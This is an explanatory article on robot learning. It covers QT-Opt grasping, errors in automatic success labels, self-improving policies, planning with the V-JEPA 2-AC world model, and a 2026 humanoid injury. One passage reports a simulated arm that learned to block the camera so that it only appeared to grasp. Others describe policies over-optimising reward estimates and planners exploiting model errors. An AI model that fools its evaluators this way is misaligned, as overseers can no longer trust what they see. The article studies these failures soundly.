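A policy trained only on the 580,000 stored attempts succeeded 87 per cent of the time. Adding 28,000 attempts that the policy made during training raised this to 96 per cent. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts exposed actions whose value the network had overestimated, which allowed training to correct those estimates.

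### How a reward at the end led to pushing and regrasping

The update in step 4 passes the value of a successful grasp back to the actions that made it possible. Suppose two blocks lie side by side. Grasping one immediately has a value of 0.30, but grasping it after separating them has a value of 0.80. If separating the blocks takes two pushes, the values become

second push:  −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.67

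first push:  −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.55

Pushing first now has a higher expected return than grasping immediately, although the reward has no term for pushing. Opening the gripper to get a better hold on a slipping object can also raise the expected return, because it makes success more likely even though it takes a few more steps.

The discount factor determines how much of this value reaches earlier steps. A success ten steps away is worth 0.35 with a factor of 0.9, but only 0.03 with 0.7. In a version that used only camera images and had no step penalty, lowering the factor from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced success on the real robots from 53 to 28 per cent. Keeping it at 0.9 and adding the penalty raised success to 63 per cent, so the penalty was the better way to encourage speed.

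The policy trained with QT-Opt knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and followed a ball that had rolled out of the gripper. The researchers tested it more systematically on a toy puzzle whose blocks had to be separated before the gripper could hold one. QT-Opt succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts and the 2016 method in 13 of 24. When the researchers pushed a tennis ball away from the closing fingers, QT-Opt still grasped it in 28 of 38 attempts, and the older method in 4 of 25. The samples are small, but the difference on the tennis ball is large.

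The algorithm could find these behaviours without demonstrations, but it needed sufficiently varied training data. Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this in simulation with data from two sources, both of which succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. One was a script that lowered the gripper, closed it and raised it again. The other was a partly trained policy, which made a much wider range of mistakes. A new policy trained on 300,000 steps from the script succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and one trained on 300,000 steps from the partly trained policy succeeded 37 per cent of the time. A policy trained on 150,000 steps from each succeeded 86 per cent of the time. The script's data contained purposeful grasps but few examples of what happened if the gripper did something else at the same moment.

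### When the automatic label is wrong

Suppose that 20 per cent of a robot's attempts really succeed and that its detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction. A thousand attempts would give these records:

| | Recorded as a success | Recorded as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 190 | 10 |
| Real failure | 40 | 760 |

Of the 230 recorded successes, 40 (about 17 per cent) are false, compared with 1.3 per cent of the recorded failures. The share of false successes is larger than the detector's error rate because there are four times as many failures as successes to mislabel. With the same detector, 38 per cent of recorded successes would be false at the 8 per cent success rate of Baxter's random attempts, but only 0.2 per cent at a true success rate of 96 per cent. Recorded successes are therefore least reliable early in training, when most grasps fail.

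Random labelling errors do little harm. If the robot mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures at random, a grasp with a true success probability p has an average label of 0.05 + 0.9p. Better grasps therefore still score higher on average, although the robot needs more attempts to measure the difference.

Errors that depend on the robot's behaviour can change which action scores best. Suppose stirring the objects makes one roll between the two photographs, and the detector wrongly records a success half the time. Stirring would then score 0.5, while a real grasp that succeeds 40 per cent of the time would score 0.41. Training would favour stirring, which would be a case of reward misspecification. None of the three projects reports this happening.

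Kalashnikov and colleagues checked the 28 failures recorded in their main test and found that 3 were actually successes. Seven robots had made 102 attempts each, so correcting these labels raises the success rate only from 96.1 to 96.5 per cent. They explain that the image comparison can miss small objects. Such errors are systematic, and could teach a policy that small objects are not worth grasping. The researchers do not describe a similar check of the recorded successes, so the audit does not show how often the detector accepted a failed grasp.

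A second sensor can help a robot recognise more of its successful grasps but also make it count more failures as successes. Levine and colleagues first checked whether the fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart. This often missed thin objects, so they added the image comparison and counted a grasp as successful if it passed either test. The combined check also accepted any failure that either test wrongly accepted. If each test wrongly accepted 5 per cent of failures, independently of the other, together they would accept nearly 10 per cent.

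Systems that practise longer tasks also need to determine whether a grasp succeeded. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) reports that, with practice, its agents develop procedures with more explicit checks of the result, because completing the planned motion is not enough evidence of a successful grasp. The agents learn to check the conditions before an action, monitor the action as it happens and check the state of the task before stopping.

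### What a correct label leaves out

Even a perfect detector would measure only whether an object had left the bin and come back. The reward in QT-Opt has no term for force or damage, so a grasp that cracked an egg without dropping it, or used far more force than necessary, would count as a success. Knocking over a closed ketchup bottle in a bin is harmless and makes the grasp easier, but on a dining table the same behaviour could break a glass or spill a drink.

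The label also doesn't record which object the robot picks up. When the researchers pushed an object out of the gripper, the policy could grasp a different one and still receive the full reward. This is fine for emptying a bin, but not when a person has asked for a particular object, such as the scissors.

Engineers can add some of these requirements outside the reward. Kalashnikov and colleagues set fixed limits on the gripper's position to prevent collisions with the surroundings. Levine and colleagues point out that a user could restrict their system's search to grasps in a chosen place. Such limits need no new training, but they work only for requirements that an engineer can write as a rule about movement.

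A grasp can also seem successful but make a later stage of the task fail. For example, a robot may hold a cup securely by its rim and then be unable to pour from it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this kind of failure in *ReTrace*. Their system reasons back over failed attempts and collects corrections that worked into a reusable skill, without provided demonstrations or changes to the model's parameters. They tested it on four tasks with a real Franka arm.

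### What the bins and objects did not cover

The test objects were new to the robots, but the surroundings were mostly familiar. Levine and colleagues trained on flat surfaces and considered only vertical grasps. They expected their method to work badly on shelves, in narrow spaces or with a very different gripper. The camera angle, lighting and wear on the fingers varied somewhat between their robots, which probably made the policy less dependent on any one set-up. Kalashnikov and colleagues added variation through image augmentation, which may help the policy handle dimmer lighting but doesn't train it on new settings such as shelves.

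The label also depends on the robot's body. Baxter's fingers could not close to a gap narrower than 37 millimetres, so the robot would fail to grasp a pencil however well it positioned its gripper. The resulting label would not be evidence that pencils are hard to grasp for a robot with thinner fingers.

The 96 per cent success rate comes from a test in which the robots returned each object to the bin, so easy objects remained available. In another test, a robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, and its success rate was 76 per cent. Many of the failures involved a small lock stuck in a corner, which the gripper could not reach because of limits on its position.

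### The arm that only appeared to grasp

Human judges can notice a cracked egg, but they can also misjudge whether a robot has grasped an object. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In related experiments, a simulated arm meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

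The reward in this example came from human judgements, not self-supervision, although people often cite it as a failure of robot learning in general. Human judgement and QT-Opt's test each check something that the other can miss. QT-Opt's test would probably have rejected the false grasp, because an empty hand has nothing to drop and the two photographs of the bin would match.

### Robots that improve from their own attempts

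By 2025, researchers were using a similar loop to improve policies that had first learned from human demonstrations. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model to imitate demonstrations and also to predict how many steps remained until the goal. The recordings supply this number automatically, since a program can count the steps to the end. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for a step is

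r = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

A movement that reduces the estimated number of steps to the goal from 30 to 24 gets a reward of 6, and a slip that increases it from 24 to 40 gets a reward of -16. Moving away from the goal and back adds almost nothing to the total, so this reward doesn't encourage the loops that GAIL's original reward can encourage. The program records a success when the estimate becomes very small. The estimates come from a frozen copy of the model, so the policy can't raise its reward by changing them.

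On a task of pushing blocks across a real table, the success rate rose from about 62 or 63 per cent to 87 or 88 per cent after roughly 20 hours of practice on three or four robot stations. The number of practice attempts was about 3 per cent of the number of demonstrations for this task in the full dataset. Behavioural cloning alone did about as well with 20 per cent of that dataset as with 80 per cent, so practice helped far more than additional demonstrations.

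The robots also practised pushing a plastic banana, which was not in the demonstrations and tends to spin when pushed off-centre. After about eight hours of practice on two stations, the success rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent, and the policy had learned to push the middle or the tips. People still supplied the original demonstrations, and one operator watched all the stations to return fallen blocks and rearrange blocks that had not moved for five minutes.

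The estimate has limits as a reward. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the camera images did not show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers added a bonus for actual success. They also warn that the model may misjudge failures unlike anything in the demonstrations. When training continued past its best point, the success rate could fall, possibly because the policy was over-optimising the estimate.

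In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had people judge success on harder tasks, including folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Each step earns a reward of −1, and a failed attempt incurs a large additional penalty so that failing early doesn't score better than succeeding slowly. A value function learns to predict the total remaining reward. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that shows whether the action improved the expected outcome. In use, the policy always receives the positive label.

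Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90 per cent on most tasks. Human judges could also enforce requirements that a simple sensor would miss, such as not spilling coffee. In one experiment, a T-shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. People still had to label the results and reset the scene, and on some tasks they also took control to correct mistakes. For box assembly, each round included 360 attempts with such corrections.

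Some systems described as self-improving don't learn from their own attempts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a Q-function to combine 64 possible actions from a frozen policy, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value. In its simulated tests, the Q-function learned only from the successful demonstrations that had trained the policy, so any improvement came from making better use of existing data.

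*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) comes closer to unattended practice. Its system, FIND, chooses which of eight manipulation tasks to practise based on current performance, and uses a learned critic to decide when to correct the original policy's actions. At the end of training, its success rate was 70.4 per cent, as judged by a vision-language model. If that model counted a fifth of failed attempts as successes and recognised every real success, the true rate would be 63 per cent.

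During a representative six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. Of these interventions, 21 were needed because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, 7 because objects had become difficult to separate, and 2 because an object had moved out of reach. The longest period without help was 48 minutes.

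## Planning with a model learned from unlabelled video

A robot could avoid many failed attempts if it could predict the result of an action before carrying it out. Researchers call a network that makes such predictions a world model. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model at Meta, mostly on internet video, and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories absent from its robot training data. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. The version that controls robots is called V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for action-conditioned.

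### Two stages of training

The first stage used over 1 million hours of video and about 1 million photographs, without any record of actions. The training program hides parts of each video, and the network has to predict what is missing. It predicts a representation, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the images, and not the pixels themselves. Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

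where x is the video with parts hidden, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, Δ marks the hidden positions and P is the predictor. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Assran and colleagues chose this target because much of a video is unpredictable, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A network that predicts pixels has to spend effort on such details, whereas an encoder can leave them out.

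If the encoder E gave every video the same representation, the predictor P could predict it perfectly, but the representation would contain no information about the video. To prevent this, the target comes from Ē, a copy of E whose weights are a slow moving average of E's. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the prediction error, while Ē changes only through the moving average.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, to predict the effects of actions. They used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of Franka robot arms, which is about 1/16,000 of the video used in the first stage. Each clip lasts 4 seconds and contains 16 frames. An action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper's position, orientation and opening change between two frames. The predictor estimates the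 representation of the next frame from the frames, gripper states and actions so far. A second loss term trains it to predict two steps ahead using its own first prediction as input, so that errors accumulate less.

The Droid recordings are unlabelled in that training used no information about which task each one showed or whether the attempt succeeded. People still had to teleoperate the arms to produce the recordings.

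### How the planner chooses an action

V-JEPA 2-AC has no network that outputs motor commands. Together with a search procedure it still forms a policy, because it turns a camera image into an action. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the system repeats these steps:

1. The encoder converts the goal image and the current camera image into representations.
2. The planner samples many sequences of actions at random.
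3. The predictor estimates the representation that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal.
5. It samples new sequences around the average of those it kept, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final average, takes a new image and plans again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, the same kind of search that the grasping robots used. The distance to the goal, ‖ẑ − z_goal‖₁, where ẑ is the predicted representation, serves as a reward with its sign reversed. The planner minimises this distance anew for every action after training, so the same network can work for any goal that a user can photograph.

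For a small example, suppose the representation contains only the gripper's horizontal position and height in centimetres. The gripper is at (0, 10) and the goal image shows it at (10, 4). The planner samples three sequences of two moves:

| Sequence | First move | Second move | Predicted end | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right 3 | Right 3 | (6, 10) | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| B | Right 6, down 1 | Right 6, down 3 | (12, 6) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
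| C | Right 4, down 5 | Right 3, down 3 | (7, 2) | 3 + 2 = 5 |

If the planner keeps B and C, it averages them to get a new plan: right 5 and down 3, then right 4.5 and down 3. This plan would end at (9.5, 4), 0.5 from the goal, because the errors of B and C partly cancel. In the next round, the planner samples plans around this average, varying them less where B and C agree. If the search stopped at this average instead, the robot would make only the first move, right 5 and down 3, then plan again from its new position.

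The real representation has 360,448 numbers per frame, more than the 196,608 colour values in the image, so its advantage comes from what it describes, not from being smaller. In the robot tests, the planner ran 10 rounds, sampling 800 candidates in each and keeping the best 10. Each candidate was a single move, limited to about 13 centimetres because larger movements are rare in the training data.

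Planning with predicted video is an older idea. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), Finn and Levine trained a network to predict video frames and used it to plan how a robot should push objects. Ebert and colleagues continued this work in *Visual Foresight* (2018). According to *Transporters with Visual Foresight for Solving Unseen Rearrangement Tasks* (2022), they dealt with objects that disappear behind others by adding connections across time to the network.

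### Tests in two unfamiliar laboratories

Assran and colleagues ran the same network on Franka arms in both laboratories without further training. They compared it with two other systems that they had also trained on Droid. Octo is a policy trained by behaviour cloning on the pooled Open X-Embodiment recordings. Cosmos generates video and had learned from 20 million hours of it. The researchers planned with Cosmos in the same way as with V-JEPA 2-AC, but only in the second laboratory. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ten trials per task in each laboratory:

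| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move a held cup | 15 | 75 | – | 60 |
| Move a held box | 70 | 75 | – | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

V-JEPA 2-AC did much better than Octo on most tasks that involved an object, but the samples are small. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent. The researchers also do not explain why picking up and placing a box succeeded more often than grasping one, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp.

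Choosing one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes with Cosmos on the same graphics processor. A pick-and-place attempt of 18 steps needed about 5 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and a hardly practical 72 minutes with Cosmos. To limit planning time, the search with Cosmos used only 80 candidates per round instead of 800, which may partly explain why Cosmos scored lower.

Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) says the model can plan with unfamiliar objects in new environments. The tests support this for simple tasks, but the researchers helped the model by choosing the camera position through trial and error and by supplying intermediate goal images for pick-and-place.

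### Camera position

The planner expresses an action in the robot's own coordinates, such as a movement of 5 centimetres along one axis. The camera is uncalibrated and the robot's base is often out of view, so the predictor has to infer from the image which way each axis points. If its estimate is off by 30 degrees, a planned 10-centimetre movement takes the gripper 8.7 centimetres in the right direction and 5 centimetres sideways. The system therefore depends on the camera's position, as do cloned policies that learn the shortcut of guessing the task from the camera view, though for a different reason.

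Assran and colleagues measured the error by moving the camera around the table, from roughly 35 to 85 degrees relative to the robot's base. At each position, the arm made 200 random movements, and the planner inferred each movement from the images before and after it. The inferred directions were rotated from the true ones by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. The average error was about 1.6 centimetres on movements of about 5 centimetres.

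Replanning after every action limits the effect of this error. In three reaching tests, the arm always came within 4 centimetres of its goal, but it did not take the most direct route. Because the error is mainly a rotation, a robot could correct it by making random movements, measuring the rotation and turning all later commands back by the same angle. The researchers suggest this correction but did not use it in their tests.

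### How a search can exploit the model's errors

The planner ranks candidates by their predicted outcomes, so a poor candidate can rank first if the model is wrong about it. In the example above, sequence A ends 10 centimetres from the goal. If the model wrongly predicted that it ended at (10, 5), its predicted distance would be 1 centimetre and it would beat both B and C. A larger search is more likely to include such an error. If the model makes an error this bad on one in a thousand candidates, a sample of 80 has an 8 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 800 has a 55 per cent chance.

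The effect resembles reward misspecification, because the planner's score favours an unwanted action, but the cause is usually distribution shift. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that world models usually learn from expert recordings, whereas a planner selects any actions that improve its score. The planner therefore tends to propose sequences that were absent from the model's training data. The remedy, which resembles DAgger, is to retrain the model on the results of the planner's own sequences.

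Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search makes a plan worse. They used existing world models in simulation and tested the current plan after every round of the search. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall. The share of problems solved rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. By round 30, the planner was failing 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point. The predicted distance was almost useless for telling failed plans from successful ones.

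Much of the trouble on this task came from faulty training data, in which the recorded positions moved only half as far as the images showed. Correcting them raised success from 39 to 82 per cent. Tian and colleagues also found a remedy that leaves the world model unchanged. A small second network estimates, from two successive predicted states, what the robot must have done to get from one to the other. The planner then minimises

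predicted distance + λ · (mismatch between the planned and the estimated actions)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. A plan that calls for a large movement but predicts a small one gets a worse score. This raised success on the wall task to 76 per cent, and from 64 to 79 per cent on a task in which an arm moves a cube.

Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner in the study, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, but six lost at most 8 per cent. The remedy brought those six no significant gain and sometimes lowered their success rate. Replanning also hides much of the effect. On the wall task, the usual procedure, which stops each search after ten rounds and then replans, succeeded 88 per cent of the time without the remedy. V-JEPA 2-AC also stopped after ten rounds, planned one short move at a time and checked the result with its camera.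 This probably gave it some protection, but Tian and colleagues did not test that model.

### Models that predict success after a failed action

A planner can exploit a model's error most easily if the error is optimistic. A model trained mostly on successful grasps may predict one whenever the gripper closes near an object. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with what real robots did, and includes a case in which the model predicted a successful grasp of a piece of fruit but the robot failed. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that showed a clean lift of a milk carton although its text instruction described a failed lift. Because the failure was given as text, this example is weaker evidence about models that predict from motor commands.

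Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this bias on 484 simulated failures kept out of training. A model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted apparent success for 80 per cent of them. The researchers then created training examples in which different actions from the same starting situation led to failure, and verified each failure by carrying out the actions. Four models trained with these examples made the mistake in 30 to 43 per cent of cases. On a physical arm, the rate fell from 90 to 33 per cent.

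Xu and colleagues also checked how well their models separated success from failure, because a model that always predicted failure would never make this mistake. With the same number of failures in training, the gap between the values for successful and failed actions was 0.124 with their paired examples and 0.014 with a policy's own failures. The gap is probably larger with the paired examples because they vary only the action, so the model cannot use the starting scene to predict the outcome. V-JEPA 2-AC trained on both successful and failed attempts from Droid, which should reduce the bias, but its tests did not measure the bias.

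### What a goal image leaves out

Even with perfect predictions, a planner that minimises the distance to a goal image can move a robot the wrong way. Suppose a cup stands 10 centimetres to the left of the gripper, and the goal image shows the gripper holding the cup 10 centimetres to the right of where the gripper starts. If the distance is measured as the gripper's distance from its final position plus the cup's, it starts at 10 + 20 = 30. Moving the gripper 10 centimetres right, without the cup, lowers the distance to 20, while moving it 10 centimetres left, to the cup, raises it to 40. A planner that looks one move ahead therefore goes right and then stops, because every further move increases the distance.

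A planner that considers four moves can find the solution, which is to go left, close the gripper and go right twice. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially, as Assran and colleagues discuss. If each move had only 10 options, there would be 10,000 sequences of four moves and 10¹⁸ of eighteen. QT-Opt avoids such a long search by using its Q-function, which V-JEPA 2-AC lacks.

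For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues therefore supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The robot worked towards them in turn for 4, 10 and 4 steps. The images contained much of the solution, since a person had already decided that the robot should grasp the object before carrying it.

The goal image also leaves out anything that is not visible at the end, so a hard collision that left everything in place would not count against a plan. Knocking over a glass would, because the fallen glass would increase the distance from the goal image. The grasp sensors in the bin-picking experiments could not have detected this.

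*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) removes the need for intermediate images by adding a second level of planning that chooses the intermediate targets. The tests used a real Franka arm in a set-up based on that of V-JEPA 2-AC, and the planners were given only the final image. The hierarchical planner succeeded in 70 per cent of pick-and-place attempts with a cup and 60 per cent with a box, while single-level planners failed.

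### Larger models and what they improve

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, and its training data contain 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot, including the grasping attempts from QT-Opt. The encoder again stays fixed.

Zholus and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured how far their predictions drifted from the true representation over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes. The lowest error L that any model reached with a given amount of computation C followed

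L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the two larger sizes to within 0.0006 on average for a real robot. The remaining error E was about 0.2, and the largest models were already close to it. More computation on the same data would therefore bring little further improvement.

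Control improved along with prediction. In simulation, models learned to reach a position with about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but none could push an object towards a target with fewer than about 10²². Larger models were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle when they were trained to predict only two steps ahead. After the researchers increased this to ten steps in the last phase of training and added higher-resolution images, larger models consistently did better than smaller ones.

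On a real Franka arm given a single final goal image, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted it in 50 per cent and completed pick-and-place in 27 per cent. V-JEPA 2-AC had reached 65 to 80 per cent on pick-and-place, but it used intermediate goal images and one camera instead of two, so its higher score does not show that the newer model is worse. The 27 per cent score still suggests that increasing model size has not solved long tasks, and the hierarchical planner's results suggest that adding intermediate targets could help.

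Changing the form of the prediction can also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects instead of small image patches. It succeeded in 86.1 per cent of attempts on four groups of arm tasks, against 35.2 per cent for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder in RoboJEPA. Replacing only that planner's predictor and keeping the patches raised success to 58.3 per cent, so the object-based design does not account for the whole gain.

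A model may also need less data than before to work in a new setting. *World Action Planner* (2026) took a model trained on limited simulated data and fine-tuned it on ten failed attempts by a real robot. The model then correctly predicted a successful placement, which none of those attempts had shown, and the robot carried out such placements.

Zholus and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found a strong correlation between average prediction error and success. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports a poor correlation, but it compared individual attempts by the same model, and found that the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A lower average error may therefore help an engineer choose between models without showing whether a particular plan will work. In the *stable-worldmodel* tests, even mild changes in the appearance of a scene sharply reduced the success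 of most models.

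## A humanoid that fell and injured a man in February 2026

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the reward and the training data and could usually repeat a failure. In February 2026 a video appeared of a humanoid robot injuring a man in China. That video is almost the only public evidence about the cause.

### The fall and the explanation for it

In footage described by Futurism, a technology news site, a Unitree G1 humanoid loses its balance while performing in front of a crowd. On the ground, it thrashes its limbs in all directions and hits a man, apparently its operator, in the nose. Later in the video, he squats with his nose bleeding.

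Reports differ on why he was so close to the robot. According to Futurism, he tried to grab it to stop it from tipping over. Origo, a Hungarian news site, writes that the robot was already flailing on the ground when he jumped in to pick it up, and attributes the injury to human error. The difference matters because holding the robot as it fell would have changed its movement, while approaching it afterwards would only have put him within its reach.

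Eren Chen, who shared the footage on X on 18 February, wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". In his account, it kicked the man while trying to get up. Futurism reports that Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, a competitor of Unitree, so he may know the technology well, but he also has a commercial interest in criticising the G1. His post cites no logs or other evidence about this robot's software. Futurism found some support for his account in other videos, where fallen G1s often, but not always, thrash.

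Unitree does not appear to have commented on the injury. Its closest statement is a warning about a newer humanoid, the H2-X. In the launch video in October 2026, Unitree told users to stay at least 2 to 3 metres away, according to *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026) from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha). When an H2-X fell at a show the next day and lost part of a leg, Unitree did not answer questions from Global Times, according to the newspaper's *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

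Several facts about the February accident remain unverified, including its exact date and whether the man's nose was broken. Most importantly, nobody has established which program controlled the robot after it fell, or whether that program was trying to make it stand up. A policy trained to track a dance, for example, might have continued the dance on the floor. Training episodes for such policies often end when the robot falls, so lying down would be unfamiliar, and the robot's movements could also look like thrashing.

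### What published get-up policies are rewarded for

Two projects trained G1s to stand up using reinforcement learning in simulation, and published their rewards. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called HumanUP, and *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called HoST.

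| | HumanUP | HoST |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for getting up | Height of hips and head, rising hips, feet on the ground, growing pressure on the feet, upright body | Height of the head, upright trunk |
| Rewards for posture | Similar movements on the left and right, suitable distance between the feet | Feet under the body, vertical shins, level ankles, standing still afterwards |
| Penalties that restrain violent motion | Torque, power, joint speed and acceleration, abrupt commands, speed of the body | Torque, power, joint speed and acceleration, abrupt commands |
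| Further limits on motion | Tracks a movement slowed to 8 seconds | Smaller range of commands, smoothness constraint |
| Starting postures in training | 10,000 face-up and 10,000 face-down | Lying on the floor or a slope, supported by a platform or a wall |
| Success on a real G1 | 78.3% from face-up, on six kinds of ground | 20 of 20 attempts, in four settings |

The success rates are not comparable, because the HumanUP tests included snow and muddy grass. HumanUP first rolls a face-down robot over, a step that succeeded in 98.3 per cent of real-world attempts.

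Both projects found that a reward for standing up can produce violent movement. HumanUP first searches for any way to get up, with only weak penalties. The two most heavily weighted rewards at this stage are 5(eʰ − 1), where h is the height of the hips in metres, and the same formula for the head. Together they give a robot about 1 per step when it is lying with both at 0.1 metres, and about 17 when it is standing with its hips at 0.7 metres and its head at 1.2. The penalty for joint speed subtracts only 0.23 per step when all 23 joints move at 10 radians per second. At 50 steps a second, one second of such movement brings a penalty of 11.5, less than the robot gains by being upright for one more step. Other penalties also apply, but the resulting policy still got up in under a second, which He and colleagues considered unsafe for a real robot.

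They then slowed the discovered movement by a factor of eight and trained a second policy to track it. Rushing no longer earned extra reward, because a robot that got ahead of the reference movement lost tracking reward. They also made the penalty for exceeding the motors' torque limits 50 times as large and the penalty for joint speed ten times as large. Slowing the reference by only a factor of four still led to large torques and speeds, and training failed when it was slowed by a factor of ten. The final policy took about 6 seconds to stand up.

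A success rate would not show this difference. He and colleagues also tested a policy trained with a reward that other researchers had written for animated characters. In simulation, it stood up from face-down positions in 99.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 92.1 per cent for HumanUP. But its commands were 30 times as jerky as HumanUP's by their measure, and it kept jumping after getting up.

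Huang and colleagues report that rewards alone tended to produce violent, jerky motion, including hard impacts with the ground and rapid bouncing. HoST therefore also restricts the commands. The controller calculates the torque τ at a joint as

τ = K · βa − K_d · v

where K is the joint's stiffness, a is the policy's output between −1 and 1, K_d is the damping and v is the joint's speed. The factor β starts at 1 and falls in small steps to 0.25 as the robot learns to stand. At the hip, where K is 150 in the simulation, this lowers the largest possible first term from 150 to 37.5 newton-metres. Without the restriction, the robot could still learn to stand up, but its motion on flat ground scored 9.52 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 2.90 with it.

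A further constraint discourages the policy from giving very different commands in two similar successive states. Removing it reduced success on the real G1 from 20 of 20 attempts to 11. Training from face-down positions required stricter limits on the hips to prevent violent motion, and training from both face-down and face-up positions together made the policy worse.

These results make it plausible that, as Chen suggests, a get-up policy with weak limits on speed and torque caused the G1 to thrash, but they do not show that Unitree used such a policy. When He and colleagues tested the G1's built-in controller, it followed a hand-crafted movement that took nearly 11 seconds and worked only from a face-up position. It succeeded in 41.7 per cent of attempts on the same six kinds of ground. Unitree may have replaced that controller in the following year, or the owner may have installed other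 software. *China's humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral 'violence test' video* (Ngo, 2025) describes a G1 in a university laboratory that slipped on a carpet and quickly sprang upright. At least one G1 could therefore recover quickly by September 2025, but the laboratory could have written that software itself.

### No term for a person nearby

Neither reward contains a term for a person near the robot. The penalties on torque and speed make a hard kick less likely, but they are meant to protect the motors and help the policy work outside the simulator. The "safety" scores that He and colleagues report measure how close the torques and joint angles come to the robot's own limits.

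The term closest to a collision penalty is HoST's stumbling penalty, which applies when the horizontal force on a foot is more than three times the vertical force. A kick to someone's face could meet that condition. However, the penalty had a weight of zero for training on flat ground, and the simulation contained no people.

A penalty for hitting people would not be enough by itself. Both policies receive only joint readings and the robot's tilt and rotation, so they cannot detect a person before contact. Huang and colleagues report that some outdoor failures involved the robot hitting its surroundings, and propose adding sensors to detect them. Engineers would also have to simulate people who approach, lean over or hold the robot. He and colleagues hit their robot with a stick and threw objects at it, and a robot running HoST stood up with an extra 12 kilograms in two of three attempts.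 Neither test resembles a man trying to lift a moving robot.

### Switching the motion prior when the robot falls

A get-up policy can also learn its style from recordings of people. But if AMP's style reward used a single discriminator for walking and getting up, it might penalise a fallen robot for not looking like someone walking. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* therefore trains one policy for the G1 with two discriminators. The recovery discriminator learns from one recording of a person falling and getting up, and the locomotion discriminator learns from one recording of walking and one of running.

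During training, the robot's tilt determines which discriminator supplies the style reward. If g is the vertical component of gravity in the robot's own coordinates, equal to −1 when the robot is upright, the recovery discriminator takes over when

|g + 1| > 0.6

The paper gives this threshold as a tilt of about 37 degrees, but g is minus the cosine of the tilt, so the formula puts it at about 66 degrees. The sine of 37 degrees is 0.6, which may explain the discrepancy. Under the formula as printed, a robot tilted by 50 degrees and still falling would earn reward for looking like a walker or runner.

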